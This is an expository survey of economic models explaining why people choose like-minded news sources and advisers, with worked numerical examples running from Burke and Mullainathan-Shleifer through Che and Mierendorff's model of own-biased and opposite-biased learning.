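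Suppose the company will fold, and Ralph reports on 25 separate pieces of evidence. He will typically recommend the job 16 times and advise against it 9 times. A woman who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of R and knows his habits multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each recommendation and divides them by 9 for each warning, so she ends at about 150,000 to 1 against. If she instead takes him for a neutral adviser, she multiplies by 3 for each recommendation and divides by 3 for each warning, and ends at almost 9,000 to 1 in favour. With enough reports, she is sure to learn the truth from a like-minded source if she knows his habits, but mistaking him for neutral is sure to make her certain of a falsehood.

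Whether real readers are more like the first woman or the second is an empirical question. Che and Mierendorff cite a finding by Chiang and Knight (2011) that newspaper endorsements of presidential candidates influence readers only when the endorsement goes against the paper's bias. This suggests that readers allow for a newspaper's lean at least partly. Endorsements are an easy case, though, since most readers know which party their paper usually supports. It is harder to know how many stories an editor saw and left out.

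### Burke and the outlet one subscribes to

In *Primetime Spin*, Burke (2008) moved the argument from advisers to news media. The readers in this model want only to make the correct decision, but they get all their news from the source most likely to confirm what they already believe, so they behave as if they enjoyed agreement. Such a reader is unlikely to change his mind. This much resembles Suen's result, but Burke adds that even a reader with no lean prefers biased news, and he traces how this demand affects the media.

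The first addition is surprising, because in the example above a person with a prior of 0.5 wants a neutral adviser. The difference arises because the reader now takes more than one report from the same source. Suppose a reader at 0.5 subscribes to a newspaper that will give her two verdicts, each based on a fresh score. (These figures are again invented, not Burke's.) If the paper uses a cutoff of 0.5, one verdict makes her right 75% of the time and, as with the repeated test in Liang's exercise, the second adds nothing. The two verdicts cancel when they disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time.

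A paper with a cutoff of one third recommends eight in nine sound companies and four in nine failing ones. If the reader takes the job only when both verdicts are favourable, she is right 79.6% of the time. By symmetry, a paper with a cutoff of two thirds would do just as well. An undecided reader should therefore prefer a paper that leans in either direction.

Burke attributes the gain to biased news being unlikely to produce conflicting reports. In this example, though, conflicts become only slightly rarer, occurring 35% of the time. The reader gains mostly because she can act on conflicting reports from the leaning paper. One recommendation and one warning together favour L by 2.5 to 1, because the warning is the stronger evidence. The same mix from the neutral paper gives her no reason to prefer either option.

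The example also casts doubt on the common advice to read one paper from each side. If the undecided reader gets one verdict from the paper with a cutoff of one third and one from the paper with a cutoff of two thirds, a conflict leaves her at even odds again. Overall she is right only 72% of the time, which is worse than with a single verdict from the neutral paper. This assumes that she can read two verdicts and must choose both sources in advance. If she can choose the second source after hearing the first, she should start with the neutral paper and then read one that leans the way the first verdict pointed. She will then be right 81% of the time. Meyer's tilted contest between workers has the same structure.

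A reader who already leans one way may want a less partisan paper when she expects to read more. The woman with the prior of 0.8 wants a cutoff of 0.2 if she will hear one verdict. If she must take two verdicts from the same paper, her best cutoff is about 0.46, which is almost neutral, and she should stay put only when both are warnings. She is then right 86.5% of the time, against 85.5% with two verdicts from a paper that shares Ralph's cutoff.

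Burke also argues that media companies slant their coverage to suit what readers want. In Burke's model, competition may not reduce this bias and may even increase it, although economists usually expect competition to discipline producers. Readers can still be better off, because competition may expand the market for news.

A last calculation, with the same scores, shows how these two effects can occur together. It assumes that everyone faces a decision like the woman's, that their priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each hears one verdict. If the only newspaper is neutral, it is useful to people with priors between 0.25 and 0.75, and everyone else's prior is too strong for its verdicts to change their decision. If two rivals replace it, one with a cutoff of 0.25 and one with a cutoff of 0.75, both are more biased than the old paper, but between them they are useful to people with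 priors from 0.125 to 0.875. The readership therefore grows from half of the population to three quarters, and the number of right decisions that newspapers add rises from 6.25 per 100 people to about 7.

People in the middle, with priors between 0.375 and 0.625, decide less well than before, and a completely undecided person is now right 69% of the time instead of 75%. Calling the change an improvement assumes that their losses and the partisans' gains count equally. It also assumes that each person bears the consequences of her own choice, which is true of a job offer and less true of a vote.

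## 2005 to 2026: two other reasons to prefer agreement, taste and trust

Burke's readers behave as if they enjoyed agreement, but they only want to choose correctly. In other models, readers do enjoy agreement, or they take it as a sign that a source is good. Someone with either motive may read the same newspaper as the woman who relies on Ralph, but might keep reading it after it stopped helping with decisions.

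### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story without lying. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leave out the earlier rate. Another can run "Turnaround in Sight" and report only the 0.2-point increase.

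In the model, a newspaper receives a figure d, adds a slant s, and prints n = d + s. A reader who believes that the figure should be b gets

ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where ū is what the news is worth to him and P is the price. The number χ measures how much he dislikes slant, which takes effort to see through, and φ measures how much he dislikes news that contradicts him. For a rational reader φ is zero. The slant that pleases any reader best is

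s = φ/(φ + χ) × (b − d)

Suppose a reader expects the economy to grow by 3% and the data show 1%. If he dislikes slant and contradiction equally, he is happiest with a newspaper that reports 2%.

A rational reader in this model wants no slant at all, which seems to contradict Calvert and Suen. The results differ because Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers print a number, which the reader can use however she likes, so slant only makes her work harder. Ralph's lean helps the woman with the job offer because he gives her only a verdict.

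For the same reason, reading both sides works better here than it did with verdicts. If another group of readers expects the economy to shrink by 1%, their favourite paper reports growth of 0%. Someone who reads both papers, whom Mullainathan and Shleifer call a "conscientious reader", can average them and recover the true 1%. They find that she gets a more accurate picture when the public disagrees than when everybody shares one belief, because then all the papers slant the same way.

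A taste for agreement can also affect the choice between advisers who give only verdicts. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each warning to stay put feels a quarter as bad to the woman as a wrong decision. Her ideal adviser's cutoff then falls from 0.2 to 0.13. He warns her about 6 times in 100 instead of 10, and she is right 83.5% of the time instead of 84%. A mild taste therefore moves her further in the direction she would have gone anyway, and does little harm. But if a warning felt as bad as a wrong decision, she would want an adviser who never warned her, and his advice would be worthless.

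### Readers who judge a source by its answers

The woman knows how often Ralph recommends sound companies and failing ones. Readers seldom know this about a newspaper or a stranger, so they have to judge the source's quality from its reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, start from the fact that a Bayesian who is unsure of a source's quality thinks better of it when its reports match what she expected.

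Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be always right or to toss a coin, and the woman gives R, the state in which the company will last, a probability of 0.8. He will recommend the job with probability 0.8 if he is always right and 0.5 if he tosses a coin. If he recommends it, she should therefore think him reliable with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. If he warns her against it, the figure is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29.

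His verdict doesn't change her decision about this job, because it moves her belief that the company will last to either 0.92 or 0.57, both above her threshold of 0.5. But it does change whom she will ask next time. If two such strangers disagree about the company, she thinks the one who recommended the job is reliable with probability 0.53 and the one who warned her with probability 0.13. On a later question where she has no opinion, she expects the first to be right 77% of the time and the second 57%. Her brother, who gives R a probability of 0.2, hears the same two people and ranks them the other way round.

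Neither stranger is biased. The woman picks Ralph before he speaks, because of where he draws the line, but she picks between the strangers afterwards, based on what they said. Still, an outlet that wants to look reliable to her has a reason to tell her what she expects, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the resulting bias can make everyone in the market worse off.

The woman's judgement of the strangers is only as good as her prior. If companies she gives a 0.8 probability of lasting actually last only half the time, a stranger's agreement with her is no evidence that he is reliable, and she should think him reliable with probability 0.5 whatever he says. Feedback helps her judge them. If the company folds within the year, she will know that the stranger who recommended it was tossing a coin, and she will think the other reliable with probability 0.67, however confident she was at the start.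 Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias where consumers get independent evidence of the truth.

It is hard to tell taste from trust by asking people. *Ideology in the News*, a summary of this line of research, observes that consumers rate like-minded outlets as more accurate and don't think they give up quality by choosing them. This fits the trust account well, though people who enjoyed agreement might say the same thing to justify themselves. The evidence that Mullainathan and Shleifer cite for a taste, that people find data less credible when it contradicts their beliefs, is just as ambiguous. A reader who had no taste for agreement and was only unsure of the source would do this too.

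### Choosing whom to talk to

*Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen, 2008) applies similar reasoning to the choice of company. Unlike the people in Suen's 2004 paper on advisers, the people here don't want information to help them make a decision. Suen points out that one voter has almost no chance of deciding a large election, yet people spend time and effort following politics. They may want to hear informed opinion for its own sake.

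In his model, some people are informed and receive a real but imperfect signal about the state. The rest receive pure noise and mistake it for a real signal. Everyone updates and then chooses a group to talk to. They want the group with the highest proportion of informed people, but nobody can see who is informed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone starts at even odds, half the people are informed, and a real signal is right 75% of the time. Someone whose signal favours R gives R a probability of 0.75. If R is true, 60% of the people who lean towards R are informed, compared with 33% of those who lean towards L. If L is true, the percentages swap. She therefore expects 53% of her own side to be informed (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 33%) and 40% of the other side. People on the other side make the same calculation in favour of their own side, so the two camps separate, each thinking its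 members are better informed.

Suen shows that the argument survives if people allow for the chance that their own signal is noise. In this example, each side would then expect 50% of its own members and 43% of the others to be informed. He also finds that if people dislike risk in the quality of their company, people with moderate beliefs prefer to talk to a random sample of the population, while those with strong beliefs still join a camp.

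He remarks that the model escapes the problem of Groucho Marx, who didn't care to belong to a club that would have him as a member. A person who knew he was uninformed would be unwelcome in the group he wanted to join, and would drive the others out of it. In the model, everyone judges everyone else against his own beliefs, so there is no agreed ranking. The members also never find out who was right, as they would if they bet on their opinions, so no ranking develops later.

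### Well-informed people and well-understood people

Even a well-informed person may be hard to learn from, because a listener can't tell how much of the person's opinion comes from evidence and how much from general outlook. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, call this outlook a "perspective", meaning the belief the person held before seeing any evidence. In their model, readers must choose between sources who are well informed and sources whose perspectives they understand well.

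Each person in the model forms an opinion by averaging his perspective with his evidence, and gives the evidence more weight the better it is. Let e be the precision of his evidence (one divided by the variance of its error), and let u be the variance of the listener's belief about his perspective. When she works back from his opinion to his evidence, the noise that remains has variance

1/e + u/e²

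She consults the person with the lowest noise. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a specialist has an e of 2, but she has never met him, so u is 4 and the noise is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. An old colleague has an e of only 1, but she knows him well, so u is 0.1 and the noise is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which means she should ask the colleague.

Sethi and Yildiz stress that the distance between two people's perspectives doesn't enter the formula for this choice, so a familiar opponent can be more useful than an unfamiliar ally. But people usually know others like themselves better, so a preference for familiar sources can look like a preference for agreement. For example, Sethi and Yildiz show that people who need advice on a series of cases tend to consult experts in their own field even when a case falls outside it.

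The preference also reinforces itself, because she learns something about the colleague's perspective each time she consults him. If people understand each other well enough at the start, everyone ends up consulting whoever is best informed at the time. If they understand each other very poorly, everyone keeps consulting the first person they asked forever. At intermediate levels of understanding, the population may split into groups whose members listen only to each other, even though everyone started out alike.

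The same uncertainty would make Ralph's warning useless to her. Suppose the woman knows that an adviser has a cutoff of either 0.2 or 0.8 but has no idea which. A warning would lower her belief in the company only to 0.67, compared with 0.31 when she knows the adviser is Ralph, and she would take the job anyway.

### A small bias in the yardstick

The woman used her own judgement to assess the strangers. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) study what happens when a reader's judgement is slightly biased and she doesn't know it. Their readers face one issue after another, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. On each issue, a reader has her own rough reasoning, from logic or experience, and reports from various sources. She never learns the truth, so she decides how much to trust a source by how closely its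 reports have matched her own reasoning, which she assumes is unbiased.

In a 2024 manuscript of the paper, Gentzkow and colleagues derive a formula for trust. Let α be a source's accuracy, the correlation between its reports and the truth. Let β be its bias, the correlation between its reports and whatever in the conservative position has nothing to do with the truth. Let a and b be the accuracy and bias of the reader's own reasoning. Her reasoning and the source's reports then have a correlation of aα + bβ. Since she believes her b to be zero, she credits all of this to the source's accuracy and divides by a:

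trust = α + bβ/a

Dividing by a is dangerous because it makes a small bias matter a great deal to someone who reasons poorly. The table shows this for invented sources and two readers with the same slight conservative bias, b = 0.1.

| Source | True accuracy | Trust of a reader with a = 0.2 | Trust of a reader with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conservative (β = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
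| Liberal (β = −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The reader with the weaker judgement prefers the conservative source to the neutral one, though the conservative source is less accurate. Her bias accounts for only 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in her own reasoning.

Telling a reader to read more widely may not help. Gentzkow and colleagues consider three sources whose only errors come from slant, one conservative, one neutral and one liberal. A reader who sees all three can weight them to produce exactly the slant she finds most credible. Wide reading therefore takes a slightly biased reader further from the truth, because she would have chosen the neutral source if she could read only one. It moderates a reader with a somewhat larger bias, who would have chosen a partisan source.

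A very accurate source can also make her overconfident. If she isn't sure how good her own reasoning is, and it matches a combination of the source's reports and the known conservative position more closely than it should, she will conclude that she reasons better than she thought, because she has ruled out being biased.

Much depends on this last assumption. Gentzkow and colleagues defend it by noting that a reader without a standard she believed in could never learn whom to trust, and could not even tell an accurate source from one that was always wrong. They also show that their main results hold if she suspects she is slightly biased. However, the readers in their model get no feedback. This is a fair description of someone following an argument about climate policy, but a poor one of someone who asks about a young company and reads a year later that it has folded.

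### Telling the reasons apart

The models imply that a preference for like-minded sources should respond differently to three changes, depending on where it comes from.

| Change | Information | Taste | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader has no decision left to make | Disappears | Remains | Remains if she still wants to know the truth |
| She sees the full evidence | Disappears | Remains | Shrinks as far as she can check the evidence |
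| She knows each source's reliability | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

Suppose the woman has already signed the contract and can't withdraw. Ralph's advice was worth 4 right decisions in 100 and is now worth none. If she still wants to hear from him and not from Leo, the reason must be taste or trust. The usual experiments on selective exposure put people in the same position, so taste or trust could explain the preference for agreement that Hart and colleagues found.

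Once she has seen the accounts and the order book, Ralph and Leo are interchangeable as advisers. A reader who only wants to decide well, or who only doubts her sources, would look at any evidence she could see without spending money or effort. Someone with a strong enough taste for agreement might refuse, so refusing such evidence is one of the clearer signs of that taste. The test is less clear for trust, because a reader who can't audit the accounts has to trust whoever drew them up.

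Readers who are told how often each source errs have no trust motive, because they learn nothing new about a source's quality from its answers. Gentzkow and colleagues find that when readers know how accurate their sources are, bias no longer makes them diverge. Ralph is still useful, since the woman knew his error rates all along. Charness and colleagues tell participants how each computerised adviser behaves, so a preference for the like-minded one can't come from doubts about quality.

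Outside a laboratory, readers may not believe the statement. Richard Suen's 2025 model of public signals with uncertain bias shows that a slight doubt about whether the signals are unbiased is enough to keep people's estimates apart. In an invented example, two readers start with estimates of 4 and 12 for some quantity, and a long series of reports averages 10. Both guess, correctly, that the reports have no bias, but each is as unsure of this as of the quantity itself. Their estimates settle at 7 and 11, and more reports will not bring them closer. If they had been certain that the reports were unbiased, both would have ended at 10.

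## 2016 to 2019: choosing sources over time

The woman who relied on Ralph asked him once and then decided. If her job offer stays open for some months, she can keep listening, change advisers, and stop when she has heard enough. In 1947, Abraham Wald asked when someone who pays for evidence should stop collecting it. Che and Mierendorff added a choice between sources to Wald's question in a 2016 set of slides, *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention*, and published the finished paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2019. They find that a like-minded source is best for a reader who is already fairly sure. A reader who is less sure should often follow a source that leans the other way, provided that delay does little harm.

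### Sources that change their line only with proof

The sources in this model resemble Omar, who recommended every sound company and warned against some failing ones, and Pia, who warned against every failing company and recommended some sound ones. Suppose that both now follow the young company for as long as the woman wants to listen. Every day, Omar recommends the job unless he finds proof that the company will fold, and Pia advises against it unless she finds proof that it will last. Such proof is a *breakthrough*, a rare report that reveals the true state.

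Breakthroughs arrive randomly at an average rate of λ per unit of time, and only when there is something to find. A woman who gives one adviser her full attention for a short time dt hears the following.

| | Omar says "take it" | Omar proves it will fold | Pia says "stay" | Pia proves it will last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company will last (R) | 1 | 0 | 1 − λdt | λdt |
| Company will fold (L) | 1 − λdt | λdt | 1 | 0 |

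She can divide her attention, giving Pia a share α and Omar the rest. Pia finds proof at rate αλ if the company will last, and Omar finds proof at rate (1 − α)λ if it will fold. Each unit of time lowers her payoff by c. Che and Mierendorff also let her discount later payoffs, but the examples below leave this out.

The woman's prior is still 0.8, so Omar is the like-minded adviser, and only his warnings can change her decision. When she listens to him, she is watching for evidence against her own view, though anyone who saw only her subscriptions could easily think she was avoiding criticism. In the slides, Che and Mierendorff call listening to Omar the "contradictory" strategy and listening to Pia the "confirmatory" one, because Pia's proof would confirm what the woman thinks. They later renamed these strategies own-biased and opposite-biased learning, respectively.

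People can use the same strategies without newspapers or advisers. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can search for incriminating evidence, and a mathematician who believes her proof is correct can search for errors in it. Both are examples of own-biased learning. A mathematician who tries to prove a conjecture she thinks is true is doing opposite-biased learning.

### What silence tells her

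Omar's usual recommendation is weak evidence for R, because if the company were going to fold, he might have found proof by now. He is certain to make it in state R and makes it with probability 1 − λdt in state L, so each short spell without a breakthrough multiplies her odds on R by 1/(1 − λdt). After a time t without a breakthrough, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(λt). If Pia finds nothing over the same time, the odds shrink by the same factor.

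Suppose that λ is 1 and the unit of time is a month, so an adviser with something to find takes a month on average. The woman starts at 4 to 1. After a month in which Omar finds nothing wrong, her odds are about 10.9 to 1, a probability of 0.92. After a month in which Pia finds nothing reassuring, they are about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. For any division of attention, her belief p moves at the speed

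dp/dt = −λ(2α − 1)p(1 − p)

until a breakthrough comes and p jumps to 0 or 1. If she gives both advisers equal attention, α is 1/2 and her belief stays where it is, because the two silences cancel.

### One report or two

Che and Mierendorff introduce their result with a simpler version in discrete time. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. In each period the reader can get a report from one adviser, which subtracts 0.125 from the payoff. The adviser finds proof with probability 0.85 if there is any to find. Che and Mierendorff state which adviser is best at each prior, and the payoffs below are calculated from their figures.

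Take a reader with a prior of 0.7. If she acts at once, she takes the job and expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Suppose she can buy one report and no more. If she asks Omar, she stays put when he finds proof that the company will fold, and takes the job otherwise. Her only mistakes are the failing companies that he misses, which happen with probability 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. Each mistake lowers her payoff by 2, so she expects

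1 − 2 × 0.045 − 0.125 = 0.785

If she asks Pia and Pia finds proof that the company will last, she takes the job. If Pia finds nothing, her probability for R falls to 0.105/0.405, or 0.26, and she stays put. Her mistakes are now the sound companies that Pia fails to vouch for, with probability 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and she expects

1 − 2 × 0.105 − 0.125 = 0.665

Omar and Pia each miss 15% of what they look for. Omar is the better adviser because when he finds nothing, the reader falls back on taking the job, which is right more often than not, whereas with Pia she falls back on staying put. Like-minded sources have the same advantage in the earlier models of a single choice.

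She can now buy a second report. If she starts with Omar and he finds nothing, her probability for R rises to 0.7/0.745, or 0.94. Taking the job then gives her 0.879 on average, compared with 0.857 if she buys another report from Omar. So she stops, and starting with Omar is still worth 0.785.

If she starts with Pia, there is a 59.5% chance (0.7 × 0.85) that Pia finds proof and she takes the job knowing that she is right. Otherwise her probability for R is 0.26. In the one-report problem she had to act on that. Here she can ask again, and since she now leans towards L, her like-minded adviser is Pia. After a second report from Pia she will be right 96.1% of the time, which is worth 0.922 − 0.125 = 0.797. The whole plan is worth

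0.595 × 1 + 0.405 × 0.797 − 0.125 = 0.793

The table compares these plans and two others that she might consider.

| Plan at a prior of 0.7 | Share of right decisions | Reports bought on average | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.700 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Omar once | 0.955 | 1 | 0.785 |
| Pia once | 0.895 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Omar, then Omar again if he finds nothing | 0.993 | 1.745 | 0.768 |
| Pia, then Pia again if she finds nothing | 0.984 | 1.405 | 0.793 |
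| Pia, then Omar if she finds nothing | 0.955 | 1.405 | 0.734 |

Asking Omar twice gives the highest accuracy, but the reader usually has to pay for both reports because Omar seldom has anything to find. Pia is likely to find proof in the first period, which saves the reader the second payment. Asking one adviser from each side is no more accurate than asking Omar once, and it costs more.

The gain from starting with Pia is only 0.008. It is at most about 0.02 at any prior in this example, so a reader who always started with the like-minded adviser would lose little. Che and Mierendorff find that with two periods, readers with priors above 0.93 or below 0.07 should act at once. Those with priors between 0.73 and 0.93, or between 0.07 and 0.27, should take one report from the like-minded adviser, and those with priors between 0.27 and 0.73 should start with the adviser who leans the other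 way.

### Acting without proof or holding out for it

When time is continuous and unlimited, the choice becomes clearer and the differences grow. Che and Mierendorff show that the best plan at any prior is one of the following.

- *Immediate action.* She does what her prior favours and reads nothing.
- *Own-biased learning.* She follows the source that leans her way. While it has no breakthrough, her belief drifts further in the direction it already leaned, until she is sure enough to act without proof.
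- *Opposite-biased learning.* She follows the source that leans against her. While it has no breakthrough, she becomes less sure, until she reaches a middle belief p\*, where she divides her attention equally between the two sources. She then waits for as long as it takes one of them to find proof.

Her belief may move a long way while she follows a plan, but she never has a reason to change to a different one.

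Why not mix the sources from the start? In the example with payoffs of 1 and −1, let V be the payoff she expects from the best plan when her belief is p, and let V′ be how fast V rises with p. While she is reading, V must satisfy

c = max over α of [ λαp(1 − V) + λ(1 − α)(1 − p)(1 − V) − λ(2α − 1)p(1 − p)V′ ]

The left side is what the reader gives up by reading for another moment. The right side is the sum of the expected gain from proof that Pia might find, the expected gain from proof that Omar might find, and the change in V as the reader's belief shifts when neither adviser finds proof. This sum is linear in α, so it is highest at one end of α's range, and she should give one adviser all her attention. The exception is when her belief is p\*, where every division of attention is equally good but only an equal split keeps her belief at p\*.

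The point at which the own-biased reader stops follows from a similar comparison. Suppose λ is 1 and she is ready to take the job. Another moment with Omar costs c and catches a failing company at the rate 1 − p, and each one he catches saves her 2. She should go on listening while 2(1 − p) is greater than c, and stop when her belief reaches

1 − c/2

With a cost of 0.1 per month, which is 5% of the difference between a right and a wrong decision, this is 0.95.

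From a prior of 0.8, the woman's belief would reach 0.95 after 1.56 months without news from Omar. This example and the ones that follow apply the paper's formulas but are not from the paper. She would wait 1.40 months on average, because he sometimes finds proof earlier. She would take a doomed job with probability 0.042, and her payoff would be 0.775.

If she follows Pia instead, there is a 60% chance that Pia proves the company sound within 1.39 months. If no proof has come by then, her belief that it is sound has fallen to 0.5, and she divides her attention between the two advisers. Only one of them has anything to find, and that adviser now works at half speed, so the proof takes another two months on average. In total she waits 1.68 months on average and never makes a mistake. Her payoff is 0.832, compared with 0.775 from following Omar and 0.6 from acting at once. Following Omar would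 save her a little over a week, but the mistakes she would make would lower her payoff by three times as much as the saved time would raise it.

The woman has reason to prefer Pia because she intends to wait for proof. She thinks the company is probably sound, so proof of that is likely to arrive soonest, and she expects Pia's breakthroughs to come four times as fast as Omar's. If she were willing to act without proof, Pia's breakthrough would only confirm her plan, and she should listen for the one kind of news that could stop her. In their slides, Che and Mierendorff advise a highly convinced reader to "better look for a surprise", and remark that for an uncertain reader, ruling out the less likely state takes too long.

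Economists had already studied sources like these in "bandit" problems, where a gambler learns which slot machine is better by playing them. Che and Mierendorff point out that nothing like own-biased learning appears in those problems. The gambler earns money while she learns, but the woman has to stop learning before she can take the job.

### How the cost of time decides it

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the best plan for every prior and cost. It uses two cutoff costs, and the lower one is strictly between zero and the upper one if the reader doesn't discount the future too heavily.

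- If the cost of time is at or above the upper cutoff, nobody reads, and everyone acts at once on her prior.
- If it lies between the cutoffs, readers with extreme priors act at once and all the others use own-biased learning.
- If it is below the lower cutoff, readers with extreme priors act at once, readers with moderate priors use opposite-biased learning, and a band of readers in between, on each side, use own-biased learning.

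As long as anyone reads at all, the readers closest to acting always follow a like-minded source, however little they lose by waiting. They are close to the belief at which they would stop reading, so own-biased learning takes them little time, and they are already so likely to be right that complete accuracy adds little. For readers further from that belief, own-biased learning takes longer and a mistake is more likely, so it loses its speed advantage and accuracy is worth more.

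The ranges below are for the woman's side of the question, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a rate of 1 and no discounting. Reversing the priors gives the ranges for the other side.

| Cost of a month | Follows the opposite-biased source | Follows the own-biased source | Acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
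| 0.3 | nobody | 0.50 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 1 or more | nobody | nobody | everyone |

The lower cutoff lies between the second and third rows, and one can find it by looking at a completely undecided reader. If anyone wants opposite-biased learning, she does. She would divide her attention and wait two months on average, so her payoff would be 1 − 2c. If she used own-biased learning, she would pick a side, say Omar's, and listen until her belief reached 1 − c/2. Call the time this takes without news T, which is the natural logarithm of (2 − c)/c. Her payoff would be 1 − c − cT/2. The two are equal when T is exactly 2, so

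(2 − c)/c = e², which gives c = 2/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.238

She should therefore wait for proof if picking a side would mean going more than two months without news before she is willing to act. Otherwise, she should pick a side. At the two-month cutoff, picking a side takes 1.43 months on average, compared with 2 months for waiting for proof, and she is wrong 6.8% of the time.

This agrees with the general formula for a reader who doesn't discount in Che and Mierendorff (2019), *Online Appendix for “Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention”*. The formula uses two losses, one for each state, where a loss is the difference between a right and a wrong action in that state. Both losses are 2 here and λ is 1. The lower cutoff is λ/(1 + e²) times the smaller loss, or about 0.24. The upper cutoff is λ times the product of the losses divided by their sum, or 4/4 = 1. Reading is therefore worthwhile for somebody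 if a month costs less than half of what is at stake, and holding out for proof is worthwhile for somebody if a month costs less than about 12% of it.

Each part of the theorem applies to the woman with a prior of 0.8 over some range of costs. If a month costs her more than 0.4, she should accept the job today. Between about 0.19 and 0.4, she should listen to Omar. At 0.3, for example, she should give him about ten days and take the job if he has found nothing. This plan is worth 0.616 to her, slightly more than the 0.6 she gets by accepting at once. Waiting for proof would give her 0.497. Below about 0.19, she should listen to Pia.

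So when readers lose little by waiting, the case for like-minded sources applies to only a few of them. Free news on the internet is not enough to put us in that situation, because the cutoffs depend on the loss from each month of delay divided by λ, the rate at which a source produces proof. If proof arrives half as often, the monthly loss must also be half as large for the same plan to be best. On a question where conclusive evidence appears once a decade, a reader with a thousand free articles a day could still be in the range where she should act on her prior or listen briefly to her own side.

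Greater impatience can also lead a reader who discounts the future to stop using opposite-biased learning. In the slides' example, the payoffs are 1 and 0.7 for right decisions and −0.5 for wrong ones, λ is 1, and delay is the only penalty for taking longer. Uncertain readers use opposite-biased learning at a discount rate of 0.3, but no reader does at a rate of two thirds.

The result depends on how one models the cost of reading. Che and Mierendorff assume that an hour with a given source costs every reader the same. In rational inattention models, a report costs more the more it is expected to reduce the reader's uncertainty, so the same report can have different costs for people with different priors. The slides include a variant of this kind that uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, to set the cost. When readers discount the future, opposite-biased learning never appeared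 in the numerical examples Che and Mierendorff tried. Without discounting, own-biased, opposite-biased and evenly divided attention can all be optimal. These are numerical results, not proofs. For somebody deciding which newspaper to read, a uniform cost seems closer to the truth, since an hour of reading takes an hour whatever she believes. It is less obviously right when the cost is mental effort.

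### Who waits and who errs

In Proposition 1, Che and Mierendorff compare readers who have different priors and each follow the plan that is best for them. The average wait is longest for readers with middle priors and falls towards both extremes. Among those who read at all, readers who use opposite-biased learning never make a mistake. Readers who use own-biased learning sometimes do, and their chance of a mistake rises as their prior gets closer to the belief at which they stop. Che and Mierendorff call the uncertain reader a "skeptic" and the confident one a "believer".

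For the two costs used above, the table shows the average wait in months and the chance of a wrong decision, as judged by the reader at the start.

| Prior for R | Plan at cost 0.1 | Wait | Wrong | Plan at cost 0.3 | Wait | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | both sources | 2.00 | 0 | Omar or Pia | 1.28 | 8.8% |
| 0.60 | Pia, then both | 1.96 | 0 | Omar | 1.09 | 10.6% |
| 0.80 | Pia, then both | 1.68 | 0 | Omar | 0.34 | 14.1% |
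| 0.90 | Pia, then both | 1.42 | 0 | act at once | 0 | 10.0% |
| 0.94 | Omar | 0.19 | 4.9% | act at once | 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.97 | act at once | 0 | 3.0% | act at once | 0 | 3.0% |

Omar's more confident listeners are wrong more often. All the listeners stop at the same belief, so those who reach it are equally likely to be wrong. But a listener who starts further from that belief listens for longer, which gives Omar more time to find the proof that would keep her from being wrong. With a cost of 0.3, Omar has 1.33 months to expose a failing company if the listener starts at 0.6, but only 0.35 months if she starts at 0.8.

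Readers with almost the same beliefs can also behave very differently. At a cost of 0.1, a reader whose belief is just below 0.931 waits 1.3 months on average and never errs, while a reader just above it waits about ten days and is wrong one time in twenty. Both are nearly indifferent between the two plans, so neither loses by her choice. An onlooker who judged them by their accuracy would wrongly think one much more careful than the other.

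Unlike its main rivals, this theory predicts that a reader's accuracy depends on her prior. In rational inattention models, a reader ends up at one particular belief for each action. In the usual drift-diffusion models, evidence accumulates in small steps until it reaches a fixed boundary, and each action has its own boundary. In both kinds of model, people who read before choosing the same action are equally likely to be right, whatever they believed at first. In Che and Mierendorff's model, people can also decide after a breakthrough that makes them certain, and how often that happens depends on their prior. An experimenter could test this by giving people different priors and checking whether their accuracy varied. However, the rival models usually fix the source, so a difference in accuracy could come from the choice of source, from news arriving in lumps, or from both. Che and Mierendorff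 acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

### Echo chambers, and their reverse

Che and Mierendorff apply their model to voters. State R now means that the right-wing candidate has the better platform for the voter. A right-wing outlet publishes news that favours the left only when that news is conclusive, and otherwise runs stories that favour the right. A left-wing outlet does the reverse.

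If voters' time is moderately valuable, everyone who reads at all reads her own side's outlet until it publishes solid evidence against her view. This is the familiar *echo chamber*, in which people hear the opinions they already hold and come to hold them more strongly. If voters' time has little value, only the more partisan readers do this. A moderately right-wing voter reads the left-wing outlet, hoping to find solid evidence for the right, because that outlet publishes evidence against its own side only when it is solid. If none appears, she comes to doubt her opinion and ends up reading both sides. Che and Mierendorff call this an "anti-echo-chamber" effect and say that no earlier theory predicted it.

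Suen's point that one vote almost never decides a large election is a problem here too. It would put almost any cost of time above the upper cutoff, so the voter would never open a newspaper. Che and Mierendorff offer another reading, in which the citizen decides nothing but gets more satisfaction from making up her mind when her opinion is more accurate. Her payoff is 1 for a correct opinion and 0 for a wrong one. The stake is then half what it was in the examples above, so the cutoffs also halve, to 0.12 and 0.5.

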